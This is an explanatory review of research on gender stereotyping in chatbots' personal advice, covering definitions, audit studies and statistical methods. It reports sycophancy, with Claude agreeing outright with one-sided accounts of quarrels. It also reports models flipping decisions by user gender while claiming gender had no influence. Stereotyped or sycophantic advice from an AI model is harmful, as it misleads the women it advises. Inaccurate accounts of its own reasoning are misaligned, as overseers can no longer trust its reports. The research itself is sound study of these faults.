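# Gender stereotyping in large language models' personal advice to women: what studies have found and how they measure it

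## What it means for a chatbot to stereotype the woman it advises

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it, and a chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. People ask chatbots for advice on pay, health, money, marriage and other personal matters. Researchers have begun to test whether that advice changes when the user is a woman, and whether it rests on beliefs about women that her request gave no reason to apply.

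In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) collected thousands of chatbot answers to requests for advice on negotiating the terms of a new job. Each request had two versions, which differed only in whether the person asking was a woman or a man. In one example, that person was a 35-year-old marketing manager. The salary targets in answers to men were $2,408 higher on average. Much of the other advice covered the same topics for both, such as health and retirement benefits. But although none of the requests mentioned children, 80% of all mentions of childcare support came in answers to women, while 61% of the mentions of stock options came in answers to men.

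Either answer would look sensible to the person who got it. A mother may be glad of the reminder about childcare. The pattern appears only when someone compares the two answers. Born and colleagues point out that a user cannot do this, because she never sees what the same chatbot would have told a man in her position.

How much this matters depends partly on how often people ask chatbots for advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. By July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all use, and "practical guidance" was among the three most common topics. That broad category includes teaching and how-to advice, according to Quartz's report on the study. Most early users were men, but the gender gap had narrowed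 dramatically.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do. About 38,000 conversations, roughly 6% of a large sample from March and April 2026, met this definition. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. On high-stakes questions, some people told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

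### What counts as a stereotype

In everyday speech, a stereotype is usually a false and unflattering belief about a group. The philosopher Erin Beeghly uses the word more broadly in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*. She writes that to stereotype a group is to characterise it as a collective, and to stereotype an individual is to judge that person by a group to which they belong or seem to belong. Her simplest example is a camp counsellor who sees a six-year-old in athletic shorts and a cap and says "he". The classification often leads to a further expectation, as when a shop assistant sees an elderly customer and expects someone who cannot work a phone. Similarly, a gender cue such as a name can lead a chatbot to classify a user as a woman, and then to suggest flexible hours because of that classification.

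A stereotype need not be false under this definition. Beeghly argues in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* that theorists should drop the idea that stereotypes are wrong because they are false. A chatbot that puts flexible hours first because the user is a woman judges her by her group, even if more women than men do want flexible hours. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to her group's average because information about her is missing. Calling it a stereotype does not settle whether such advice can ever be good.

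This definition is broad enough to include some stereotyping that looks harmless. In one of Beeghly's cases, a panicked parent in an emergency room assumes that the person in the white coat is a doctor. A stereotype in a chatbot's answer is therefore not enough to show that the answer is morally wrong.

Beeghly is also writing about thoughts, and whether an LLM has any is disputed. Audits (studies that send a model many controlled requests and compare the answers statistically) do not have to settle this, because they examine text. In an audit, saying that a chatbot stereotypes women means that its answers vary with the user's apparent gender, or that an answer assumes something about a woman that only her gender could have suggested.

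Stereotypes can also be descriptive or prescriptive. A descriptive stereotype generalises about what women are like or usually want, while a prescriptive stereotype generalises about what women ought to be like or ought to do. *An Account of Normative Stereotyping* (Barnes, 2022) draws a similar line, but reserves "descriptive" for cases where people take certain properties to define an individual because of her group. Beeghly tells of a colleague, a woman of Asian descent, who grew up believing that she was loud because people kept commenting on her voice and sometimes suggested that she quiet down. They expected her to be soft-spoken, and their attempts to correct her show that the stereotype was prescriptive.

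Advice makes it hard to separate generalisations about what women do from instructions about what they should do. For example, an answer based on the belief that women usually ask for less money reaches the user as a recommendation that she ask for less.

Some stereotypes are flattering. The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske have argued that sexism has a hostile and a benevolent side, and *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996) introduced a questionnaire to measure both. Hostile sexism is antipathy towards women, especially those who seem to be taking power from men. Benevolent sexism, which feels kind to the person who holds it, is the belief that women are wonderful and pure, and that they need men to protect and provide for them. It includes the idea that women should be rescued first in an emergency.

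In *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy*, Glick, Fiske and colleagues (2000) gave the questionnaire to more than 15,000 people in 19 countries. Countries that scored high on hostile sexism tended to score high on benevolent sexism too, and national averages on both predicted gender inequality as measured by the United Nations. Women mostly rejected the hostile statements but often accepted the benevolent ones. Only the Dutch sample was close to representative, and many of the others consisted entirely of students. A correlation across 19 countries also cannot establish that benevolent attitudes cause inequality.

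The proposed mechanism is reward. Hostility punishes women who leave conventional roles, while protection and admiration go to women who stay in them, and Glick and colleagues argue that reward secures conformity far better than punishment does. Praise can confine women in this way even when nobody intends it. *An ambivalent alliance* (Glick and Fiske, 2001) says that positive stereotypes are "not necessarily benign". *BS at Work* (Glick) cites a survey of managers in the energy industry in which women reported receiving less criticism than their male counterparts, which is pleasant but also gives them less to learn from.

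In a polite chatbot, the form of stereotyping to look for is the benevolent one. The answers that Born and colleagues collected were individually plausible and not overtly discriminatory. Suggesting that a woman negotiate for wellness support seems caring, but it can look like stereotyping if the chatbot suggests that a man with the same question negotiate for equity instead.

### Advising a woman and judging one

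Much research on bias in LLMs concerns people whom a model describes or evaluates, such as job applicants, borrowers or defendants. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, calls fairness towards such people third-person fairness and fairness towards the user first-person fairness. The same terms apply to bias, so first-person bias means treating users differently. The study focused on users because people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen those of others.

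A model that screens CVs fairly may still advise women differently from men, because the two tasks give it different information. In screening, the model scores a CV against the criteria in a job description, and a tester can change the name to see whether the score changes. A request for advice often leaves out the most important information, which is what the user wants. The model then has to infer it, and the user's gender may be one of the few facts available.

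Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, illustrate the result with a request for help in a salary negotiation, where one user gets assertive tactics and another gets hedged suggestions. A test of how the model ranks people would miss this difference, because the model hasn't ranked anyone. They conclude that a good score on third-person tests cannot replace a test of how a model treats its users. This supports running both tests, but they did not run both on the same models, so it isn't evidence that any particular model passes one and fails the other.

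Third-person bias is also easier to police, because an employer usually has the records needed to compare the terms offered to women and men. No one has comparable records of private advice unless a researcher generates them.

### Stereotyping and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a different fault from stereotyping. Anthropic defines it as excessive agreement with a person's perspective when the assistant should challenge it. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of the conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. In a common pattern, the user gave one side of a quarrel and Claude agreed outright that the other party was wrong.

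A chatbot stereotypes a woman when it fills in what she hasn't said with assumptions about women. This differs from sycophancy, in which the chatbot echoes a view the user has expressed. If a woman writes that she ought to give up her job for her husband's career, a chatbot that agrees at once is echoing her. But if she asks only whether to accept a promotion, and the chatbot turns to the strain on her family, it has raised a concern she didn't mention. Swapping the user's gender helps to tell the cases apart, because a merely sycophantic model would agree just as quickly with a man who offered to give up his job for his wife's career.

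Stereotyping and flattery can occur together. A chatbot might agree with a traditional view more readily when a woman expresses it than when a man does. Born and colleagues also raise the possibility that models favour whatever a typical woman or man would approve of, which would amount to flattering users based on a guess about what they are like. Their ratings from human volunteers fit that idea, but they say their study design cannot establish it.

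### Difference, assumption and omission

How LLMs work affects what a study can detect a little. A model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and it picks up the associations in that text. Early language models completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then reward it for the kinds of answer they prefer.

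Eloundou and colleagues found that bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after the reward stage than before it in the models and tasks they compared, all from 2024 or earlier. For example, they asked a version of GPT-4o-mini from before the reward stage "What is 44:4". It brought up infants when the user was named Melissa and chromosomes when the user was named Anthony. The finished model gave both users the same correct division.

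Answers also vary from run to run, even when the request and the name stay the same. In a public collection of chats, one user had asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes chose one meaning and sometimes the other, and how often it chose each depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", this dependence disappeared. A difference between two answers may therefore be due to chance, so researchers have to compare distributions of answers; Born and colleagues analysed 86,000 queries.

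The most direct thing to look for is a difference between the answers given to women and to men, which can occur even when neither answer mentions gender. In the second of Born and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended salary targets $15,915 higher on average for candidates with men's names than for those with women's names. Reading a single answer wouldn't reveal this difference, because it would contain a salary figure and no remark about women.

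How much difference a study finds depends on what it counts. Eloundou and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's answers, to decide whether pairs of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. On random English prompts, it labeled fewer than 0.1% of pairs this way. This is consistent with the later salary figure because their prompts covered everything people ask ChatGPT, not just salaries. A judge would also be unlikely to label a somewhat low salary target harmful in a single pair, though the difference shows clearly in an average over thousands.

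A chatbot can also give women and men different advice without stereotyping them. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied how much of their money GPT-5.2 told people to hold in shares. One third of the gap between women and men came from gender labels on otherwise identical prompts. The other two thirds came from differences in the prompts that women and men wrote, which may have warranted different advice.

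A chatbot can make an unstated assumption about a user without changing its recommendation. Beeghly describes an employer who interviews a young woman, silently expects her to have a baby within ten years, and hires her anyway. Comparing hiring decisions would not reveal that expectation. Similarly, a chatbot might advise both a woman and a man to accept a post abroad, but tell only the woman that she will want to be settled before she starts a family. A study that recorded only the recommendations would score the two answers as equal. To find the assumption, researchers have to read the answers and check which claims about the user came from the user.

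Stereotyping by omission is harder to see than different answers for men and women or stated assumptions about the user. If a woman with a full-time job asks how to keep up with the housework, the chatbot might give her a good weekly schedule but not mention that her husband, whom she has brought up, could do half of it. A man who asks the same about himself and his wife might get the same schedule. The answers match and assume nothing about the user, but hers leaves out an option that might have helped her most. A researcher can catch this only by deciding beforehand what a good answer would contain. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest rating answers against a checklist of the information that each task requires. Whoever writes the checklist has to decide what a woman in that position needs to hear, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

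## How a chatbot learns or guesses that the user is a woman

A text chatbot cannot see or hear the user, so it can learn or guess that she is a woman only from gender cues in the conversation. Abeliuk and colleagues sort these cues into three kinds: names and other surface markers, writing style and dialect, and stated identity.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request in a new accounting job. Her name might hint at her gender, as in "My name is Carolina. What salary should I request?" Her writing style might also hint at it, as in "I was sort of wondering, could we maybe work out what salary to request?" Or she might state it directly, as in "I'm a woman. What salary should I request?"

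Each of these cues carries information about more than gender. A name can also suggest ethnicity, class and age. In Chile, the name María Quispe suggests an ethnic background and a social position as well as a gender. In the United States, Latoya and Bronwyn are both women's names, but they suggest different races. Abeliuk and colleagues accept these other associations because names without them would not resemble real ones. As a result, when a model responds differently to different names, the difference may have little to do with gender.

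Writing style is a less reliable cue. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) summarises claims from research since the 1970s that women use more hedges (such as "maybe" and "I think"), politeness markers and indirect requests than men. Later reviews that pooled many studies confirmed some differences but found that they depend on the context. Many men also hedge, and style varies with region, education and how formal the writer thinks the occasion is.

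The model has the least to guess when the user states her gender, but doing so can change what she seems to be asking. Someone who writes "I'm a woman" before a question about salary may appear to want an answer that takes gender into account. Some statements reveal both the user's gender and facts that should affect the advice. "I'm a mother of two," for example, gives the model a good reason to mention childcare.

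### Testing one cue at a time

Abeliuk and colleagues propose five principles for audits of how chatbots treat their users:

- **Semantic equivalence.** Every version of a request should ask for the same thing. With names and stated identity, the rest of the request can stay the same word for word. With writing style, the wording is the cue, so only the meaning can match.
- **Ecological validity.** The cues should be ones that real users give, and not ones that a researcher invented for maximum contrast.
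- **Multi-signal analysis.** Researchers should test cues separately and together. Crossing names with stated gender, for example, shows whether a statement strengthens or weakens the effect of the name.
- **Realistic interaction.** The requests should resemble real use and, where possible, the conversation should run for more than one turn.
- **Diverse outcomes.** A study should measure several aspects of each answer, such as its tone, vocabulary and content. Researchers should choose the measures in advance, so that they cannot report only the ones that happened to show a difference.

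Their own case study used Chilean names. They wrote 27 requests for advice in Spanish, three in each of nine areas, including employment, health, law and travel. One user was in a custody battle, and another wanted to prepare for an open mic night. Each request began with the user's name. To test gender, they chose ten women's names and ten men's names that suggested neither high nor low social status, such as Carolina and Rodrigo. To test gender and status together, they used 118 full names. They tested GPT-4o mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and the newer Qwen-3.6-27B.

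Gender made little difference. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only the first two models, described the average effects of both gender and status as small and mostly not statistically significant. The clearest differences were between high-status and low-status names in employment advice. GPT-4o mini was more positive towards people with high-status names, by about half a standard deviation, while Qwen-2.5-7B was more positive towards people with low-status names.

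The study could easily have missed a modest gender difference, because ten names and three requests gave only 30 answers per gender in each area. Some of the measures were also noisy. When pairs of people rated how helpful the same answers were, their ratings correlated at only 0.15.

### Replies to woman-associated language

In autumn 2026, the press article *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reported on Johns Hopkins University research into how chatbots reply to language more common among women. The research concerned workplace documents, not personal advice, but it is the most direct test of writing style as a gender cue.

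In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real chatbot requests in two styles. Of these requests, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. The woman-associated version had more hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we", while the man-associated version was direct and plain. They then compared the replies of GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

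The woman-associated requests tended to get simpler and less formal replies, most clearly for emails and job applications, though this varied somewhat between models. The paper also describes the replies as shorter, but the difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails.

Van Koevering and Field call the effects large, but they give no standardised effect size for the main comparison, and the averages are close. GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for the woman-associated requests and 63.1 for the others on a formality scale based on parts of speech. In a follow-up experiment, its job applications required a reading level of about grade 13.3 in one case and 13.7 in the other, a difference that would be hard to notice in a single letter.

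The models may have been mirroring the user's style. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies, and usually far less. But this doesn't rule out mirroring, because the 34% is a share of all the variation among replies, much of which arises because people asked for different documents. The gap between the two styles is only a small part of that variation, so mirroring could explain little of the total and still explain most of the gap.

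The woman-associated rewrites also seemed less realistic to annotators, who rated them 3.35 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.33 for the man-associated versions. In one example, the woman-associated version of a request for a sailing instructor's cover letter added that it was "our responsibility to make her stand out, after all". Hedges and tag questions are much rarer in ordinary use. In the collection that supplied the requests, hedges appeared in about 5% of sentences and tag questions in fewer than 1%.

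The wording can also change the task slightly. In the paper's main example, the reply to "Let's compose an email together" opened with an offer of help, while the reply to the direct request began with the draft. A chatty opening could lower a reply's scores for formality and complexity even if the two drafts were equally good.

In the follow-up experiment, Van Koevering and Field also added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The name had no significant effect on the complexity of the replies. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B. The classifiers identified the style of a request with 99% accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 72%.

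Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may be using style as a stand-in for gender. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a classifier could detect hedges equally well in a model that doesn't associate hedging with women. Field told Dunham that anyone who writes this way could get less sophisticated output. If more women than men write this way, women would get more of that output, even if the model never guesses the user's gender.

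Dunham also quotes Van Koevering as saying that an AI judge chose the output for the man-associated style "most of the time". The judge, GPT-4, compared 105 pairs of documents on questions including which author seemed more competent. It preferred the man-associated version in 25 pairs and the woman-associated version in 11, and called 67 a tie.

### Why the choice of cue changes the result

Two large studies tested whether it matters how a model recognises that a user is a woman, and both found that the conclusions depended on the cue. If a model applied a fixed set of beliefs about women once it recognised one, a name, a statement and a chat history should all lead to similar advice.

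*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of telling a model about a user's gender, age or race. The researchers gave a name or a stated identity, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the text a service places before the conversation. They also used earlier conversations, some written by real people and some by an LLM. The seven models tested were GPT-4o mini and models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

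One study looked for differences between groups of users in 24 combinations of a task and a user characteristic. The groups got significantly different results in 20 combinations when users stated their identity in their own message, but in only one when the system prompt gave a name. Chat histories from real people produced differences in nine combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. Differences were most common when the model judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, followed by questions about whether to see a doctor.

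These counts cover age and race as well as gender, and many of the strongest gender effects set non-binary users apart from women or men, so the counts don't measure how differently the models treated women and men. One of the paper's examples does compare the two. Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a question when given no information about the user. It also answered "yes" when the user gave a man's name, but "no" when the user gave a woman's name. When users stated their gender, both women and men got "no". In this example, a study would have found a difference between women and men if it tested only names, but not if it tested only stated gender.

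For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal problems to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They used names, stated identity and chat histories as cues to the user's gender. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, women appeared to get the more favourable answers with at least one cue and men with another, and the difference between the cues was too large to put down to chance.

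The gaps were small. Across all nine cases, the average result for women ranged from 2.4% below the average for men to 4.6% above it, depending on the cue. For GPT-5.2's salary recommendations, the range was from 0.1% below to 0.7% above. This helps explain why the direction changes so easily. When the true difference is close to zero, a cue's other effects can determine whether women or men have the higher average.

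A cue to the user's identity also changes other features of the prompt. In this study, adding a chat history lengthened a typical request from 42 words to 182 or 288, and made the text harder to read and much more positive in tone. For race, Tonneau and colleagues found that answers to two groups signalled by the same kind of cue were more alike than answers to one group signalled by two different kinds of cue. They report similar results for gender, but these come only from prompts that also signalled Black or White users, so they may partly reflect race.

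### Stated gender and safeguards

Names may reveal bias that explicit statements of gender conceal. Developers use post-training to discourage models from treating people differently by race or gender, and this training may be more likely to take effect when a prompt mentions either explicitly than when a name or dialect implies it. Abeliuk and colleagues, drawing on an audit by Salinas and colleagues, cite this as a reason some auditors prefer implicit cues. They also cite research by Hofmann and colleagues on African American English, in which dialect alone brought out stereotypes that post-training had hidden but not removed.

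By contrast, Weeber and colleagues found the most differences when the user's identity was stated and the fewest when a name appeared in the system prompt. They suggest that a model may treat the statement as a request for personalised advice, even when the user's identity is irrelevant to the question. Both accounts could be right, because post-training might stop a model from insulting women as a group but not from adjusting its advice for a user who mentions that she is a woman.

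Names can also be a strong cue. Born and colleagues used both stated gender and names, and the large salary gap they found in Claude Sonnet 4.6 came from names alone. The near-zero gaps found elsewhere came from different models and differently worded questions, so a finding that names have no effect on one model is poor evidence about another.

### Guessing gender from a chat history

Most users don't introduce themselves or state their gender, so the model usually has only the conversation so far to go on. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can learn about users this way. They used real conversations between LLMs and people who had separately reported their gender and other characteristics.

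Researchers asked Kimi K2.6, with its extended reasoning switched off, to guess each user's gender from a single conversation. It scored 58.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Always guessing the most common gender would have scored 49.8. Kimi guessed "male" too often, so it would have classified many women as men if they wrote nothing about their gender.

This seems to contradict earlier work in which models inferred such characteristics well. Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that those studies used explicit mentions, conversations written by an LLM, or stereotypical cues (which their own group tested in 2025). Real people give far fewer hints. Conversations an LLM writes in the role of a woman may also contain the stereotypes the researcher wants to test for.

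Although the models guessed users' gender poorly, their advice still differed between gender groups. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B questions about salaries, health, benefits, law and politics after the real conversations. In one of their two collections of conversations, all three models recommended significantly different salaries to different gender groups, but the differences were only on the order of $100. Recommendations differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

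The recommended salaries varied much more with the topic of the earlier conversation than with the user's gender. The models recommended higher salaries after a discussion of luxury travel and lower ones after a discussion of budget travel or looking for work. The salary questions already included the job, the location and the person's experience, so the earlier topic should have been irrelevant.

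Topics can still produce differences between groups. Younger users talked about looking for work more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. If women more often raised a topic that lowers the recommendation, a model could treat them worse on average without classifying anyone as a woman. That would not be stereotyping in the sense used here, but an audit that compared only the averages could not distinguish it from stereotyping.

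Tonneau and colleagues found direct evidence that a cue can change a model's answers even when the model does not identify the user's group from it, though they tested this only for race. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet it changed its answers more than the other two models did when requests used that dialect.

### Memory

Chat services increasingly store information about users from one conversation to the next. A cue that a woman gives once can then affect answers to later questions that contain no cue. For example, she might ask in March for help with a message to her husband, signed "Carolina", and ask in June what salary to request. If the service has stored her name or the fact that she has a husband, the model can use it when answering the salary question.

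Abeliuk and colleagues note that a chatbot's memory can hold all three kinds of cue: the user's name, her writing style in old conversations, and facts she has stated. It can also hold the topics she has discussed. If the effect that Neplenbroek and colleagues found carries over to stored conversations, a woman might get a lower salary recommendation only because she once planned a cheap holiday.

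Researchers can imitate a chatbot's memory by adding a line of stored information about the user to a request. Tonneau and colleagues did this for names and stated identity, following the method of OpenAI's study of user names. This method tests only how one remembered fact affects one answer. Because a service can accumulate hints over months, Abeliuk and colleagues want audits to cover longer interactions.

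The position of stored information in the model's input may also affect its advice. Weeber and colleagues found that cues in the user's own message had stronger effects than cues in the system prompt, which they attribute to the message coming later. They acknowledge that Neumann and colleagues found more bias when the information was in the system prompt. Two services that run the same model and store the same fact about a woman could therefore give her different advice because they insert the fact in different places.

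## Comparing answers to matched prompts

A prompt pair is two requests that differ only in the gender cue. Economists used the same idea in a well-known experiment published in 2004, in which they answered job advertisements with invented CVs. CVs with white-sounding names, such as Emily, got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha. Eloundou and colleagues place their study of ChatGPT in this tradition.

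Researchers write two versions of a request, such as "What salary should I ask for in this accounting job?", that differ only in the gender cue, for example the name Carolina or Rodrigo. They send each version to the model many times in separate conversations and turn every answer into a score, such as a salary in dollars, a word count, or 1 if the answer mentions childcare and 0 if it doesn't. They then subtract the average score for one version from the average for the other.

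In such a study, the researcher decides which cue goes with which request. Abeliuk and colleagues assigned names to identical requests at random, so they could attribute any systematic difference in the answers to the names. This isn't possible with real conversations, because women and men often ask for different things. In the prompts that Choukhmane and colleagues collected, men mentioned stocks much more often, while women more often mentioned debt and safe investments such as certificates of deposit. Matched prompts deliberately remove these differences, so a study that uses them can't measure how the differences affect the advice.

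The average difference can be written as:

D = (1/m) × Σᵢ (W̄ᵢ − M̄ᵢ)

Here m is the number of different requests, and i stands for any one of them. W̄ᵢ is the average score of the answers to the woman's version of request i, and M̄ᵢ is the average for the man's version. Σᵢ means the sum of the differences for all the requests.

Suppose a study has two requests. For an accounting job, the model recommends $70,000 on average to women and $72,000 to men. For a teaching job, it recommends $61,000 to women and $60,000 to men. The differences are −$2,000 and +$1,000, so their average, D, is −$500. D is negative because women got lower figures on average, even though they got a higher one for the teaching job.

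### Why one striking pair proves nothing

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) includes a pair of Grok 4 answers to a user who had posted photos of a three-year-old hatchback online and wanted a caption and some cheap accessories. The answer favoured rugged textures and a no-nonsense tone when the user was male, and emojis, the word "cute" and pastel or floral patterns when the user was female.

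This looks like a stereotype, but with only one answer to each version, a reader can't tell how often Grok 4 gives such answers or whether a second run would have offered the floral patterns to the man. The question also came from a method designed to find questions that bring out bias, so it isn't a typical request.

Eloundou and colleagues show how easily chance can produce a pair like this. If a chatbot answered the earlier request for "ECE" projects with education half the time and engineering the other half, whatever the user's name, the woman would get education projects and the man engineering projects in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). These pairs would look like stereotyping even though the name had no effect. In another 25%, the woman would get engineering projects and the man education projects.

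They therefore calculate a net rate:

net rate = forward rate − reverse rate

The forward rate is the share of pairs in which the difference fits the stereotype, and the reverse rate is the share in which it goes the other way. In the ECE example, the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0, which is correct.

Suppose, in another invented case, that 30 out of 1,000 pairs fit a stereotype, 18 reverse it and 952 do neither. Then 4.8% of the pairs differ, but the net rate is 1.2%. Publishing the 30 pairs without the 18 would make the chatbot look much more biased than the full results do.

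Even the 1.2% could be due to chance. If the name had no effect, each of the 48 pairs that differ would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would come up about 11% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that probability is below 5%. If the study had ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 300 to 180, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

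The net rate can also hide real effects, because they cancel out if women's names lead a chatbot to follow the stereotype on some requests and reverse it on others. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) avoids this by counting every decision that flips, in either direction, when the genders are swapped. All seven models in the study flipped some decisions, and some models often did so while reporting that gender had no influence. But a count of flips can overstate the effect of gender, because some models would change their decision even if they got exactly the same prompt twice. The count therefore means little without a comparison to that baseline.

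### The size of a gap and the number of answers needed

Cohen's d is a common measure of how large a gap is compared with the ordinary variation among answers:

d = (average for men − average for women) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Researchers can also subtract in the other order, which only changes the sign. Born and colleagues found salary gaps of d = 0.14 to 0.56 in the four models in their second experiment: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini.

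If salary recommendations follow a bell curve, d = 0.56 means that a randomly chosen recommendation to a man will be higher than a randomly chosen one to a woman about 65% of the time. The woman will get the higher figure in the other 35% of pairs, so a model with a clear bias against women will often appear to favour them if someone compares only one pair of answers.

The same loss to a woman can give a small or a large d. If a model's salary recommendations typically vary by $10,000, a gap of $1,000 gives d = 0.1. If they vary by only $1,000, the same gap gives d = 1. A study of salaries should therefore report the gap in dollars as well.

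The smaller d is, the more answers a study needs. *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) offers the rule of thumb that a study with about 16/d² observations per group has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% threshold. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Cohen's d | Answers needed for each gender | Chance that a random answer to a man is higher than one to a woman |
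|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | about 800 | 54% |
| 0.28 | about 200 | 58% |
| 0.56 | about 50 | 65% |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many answers. Born and colleagues sent each model 20,000 queries, about 10,000 per gender, which is enough to detect a d of about 0.04 or larger. Abeliuk and colleagues had 30 answers per gender in each area of advice, which is enough to detect only a d of about 0.73 or larger. Their study would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a gap the size of the largest one Born and colleagues found.

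Lehr calls the rule a crude approximation. It also assumes that the answers are independent, which they are not if every run uses the same request and the same name. Eight hundred answers to "Carolina" about one accounting job would show a lot about that name and job but little about how the model advises women in general, so researchers also need many names and many requests.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an odds ratio instead of d. Suppose 40 out of 100 answers to women mention childcare, compared with 20 out of 100 answers to men. The odds are 40/60 for women and 20/80 for men, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. The answers to women mention childcare only twice as often, so reading the odds ratio as a ratio of percentages would overestimate the gap.

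For each of 25 things a candidate could negotiate, Born and colleagues used an odds ratio to compare how highly the models ranked it for women and for men. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 2.32 for remote or hybrid work, which the models ranked higher for women, to 0.61 for stock options, which they ranked higher for men.

If a study tests 25 items at the 5% threshold, about one would appear significant even if gender made no difference. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.2% for each item. In Born and colleagues' study, 24 of the 25 items met this stricter threshold.

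A stricter threshold requires more answers. The Bonferroni correction for five tests gives a threshold of 1%, for which Lehr replaces the 16 with 23.5. Detecting a d of 0.14 would then take about 1,200 answers per gender instead of 800.

### Replaying real chats with different names

The October 2024 OpenAI study by Eloundou and colleagues was the first large test of this kind to use real chats. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini, which are now old models.

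The researchers started with 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, written in late 2023 and early January 2024. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different name could change the chatbot's first reply, and the user's next message might then no longer make sense.

The main gender comparison used 30 common American first names, such as Jessica and Matthew. The model answered each prompt for two randomly chosen women's names and two men's names, which gave four comparisons per prompt. It received the name either through ChatGPT's memory or through a profile that users can fill in.

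GPT-4o compared two answers to the same prompt and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom. The researchers didn't tell it who had received which answer. When they did so in an early version, it called almost any difference harmful, often even after they swapped the labels. They also showed it each pair in both orders, and found that its gender ratings agreed closely with people's on a sample they checked.

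One of the most stereotyped pairs came from a request for a joke about falling demand for oil in China. The answer to Kimberly compared it with the desire for a new designer handbag, and the answer to Robert with the desire for a new sports car.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, which give a model more choice about what to write. It was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo when users asked for a story, but stayed below 1% on every task for the other five models.

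Little of this is due to chance. Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's reverse rate was about a tenth of its forward rate, compared with more than half in the invented example of 30 and 18 pairs.

The random chats included requests to debug code or translate a phrase, so the overall rate could be below 0.1% even if one kind of advice had a serious problem. If one chat in a hundred asked for relationship advice and 5% of the answers contained a harmful stereotype, those answers would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

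Eloundou and colleagues sorted prompts into 66 common tasks. These included career, medical and legal advice, but none concerned marriage or family. The study therefore gives no separate stereotyping rate for some of the most personal questions that women ask.

The result also depended on how the model learned the name. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from the user's profile. The instructions that accompany a profile may partly explain this, because they describe the information as irrelevant to 99% of requests.

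The results were different when the researchers compared the same answers on measures other than harmful stereotypes. They found no significant difference between answers to women and men in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality. But when the judge was asked which answer in a pair used simpler language, it chose the answer to the woman 52.1% of the time, counting ties as half. With 100,000 prompts, even this small difference is statistically significant, but it may not matter to users, because people often disagreed with the judge about which answer was simpler.

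### Measuring the amount of information

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, asked whether women and men get equally informative answers. They collected 434 questions about education, jobs, investment and health from Reddit, Quora and the finance site MarketWatch, including one from someone who had lost a sales job and hated cold-calling. They prepared a woman's version and a man's version of each question and sent both to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer models.

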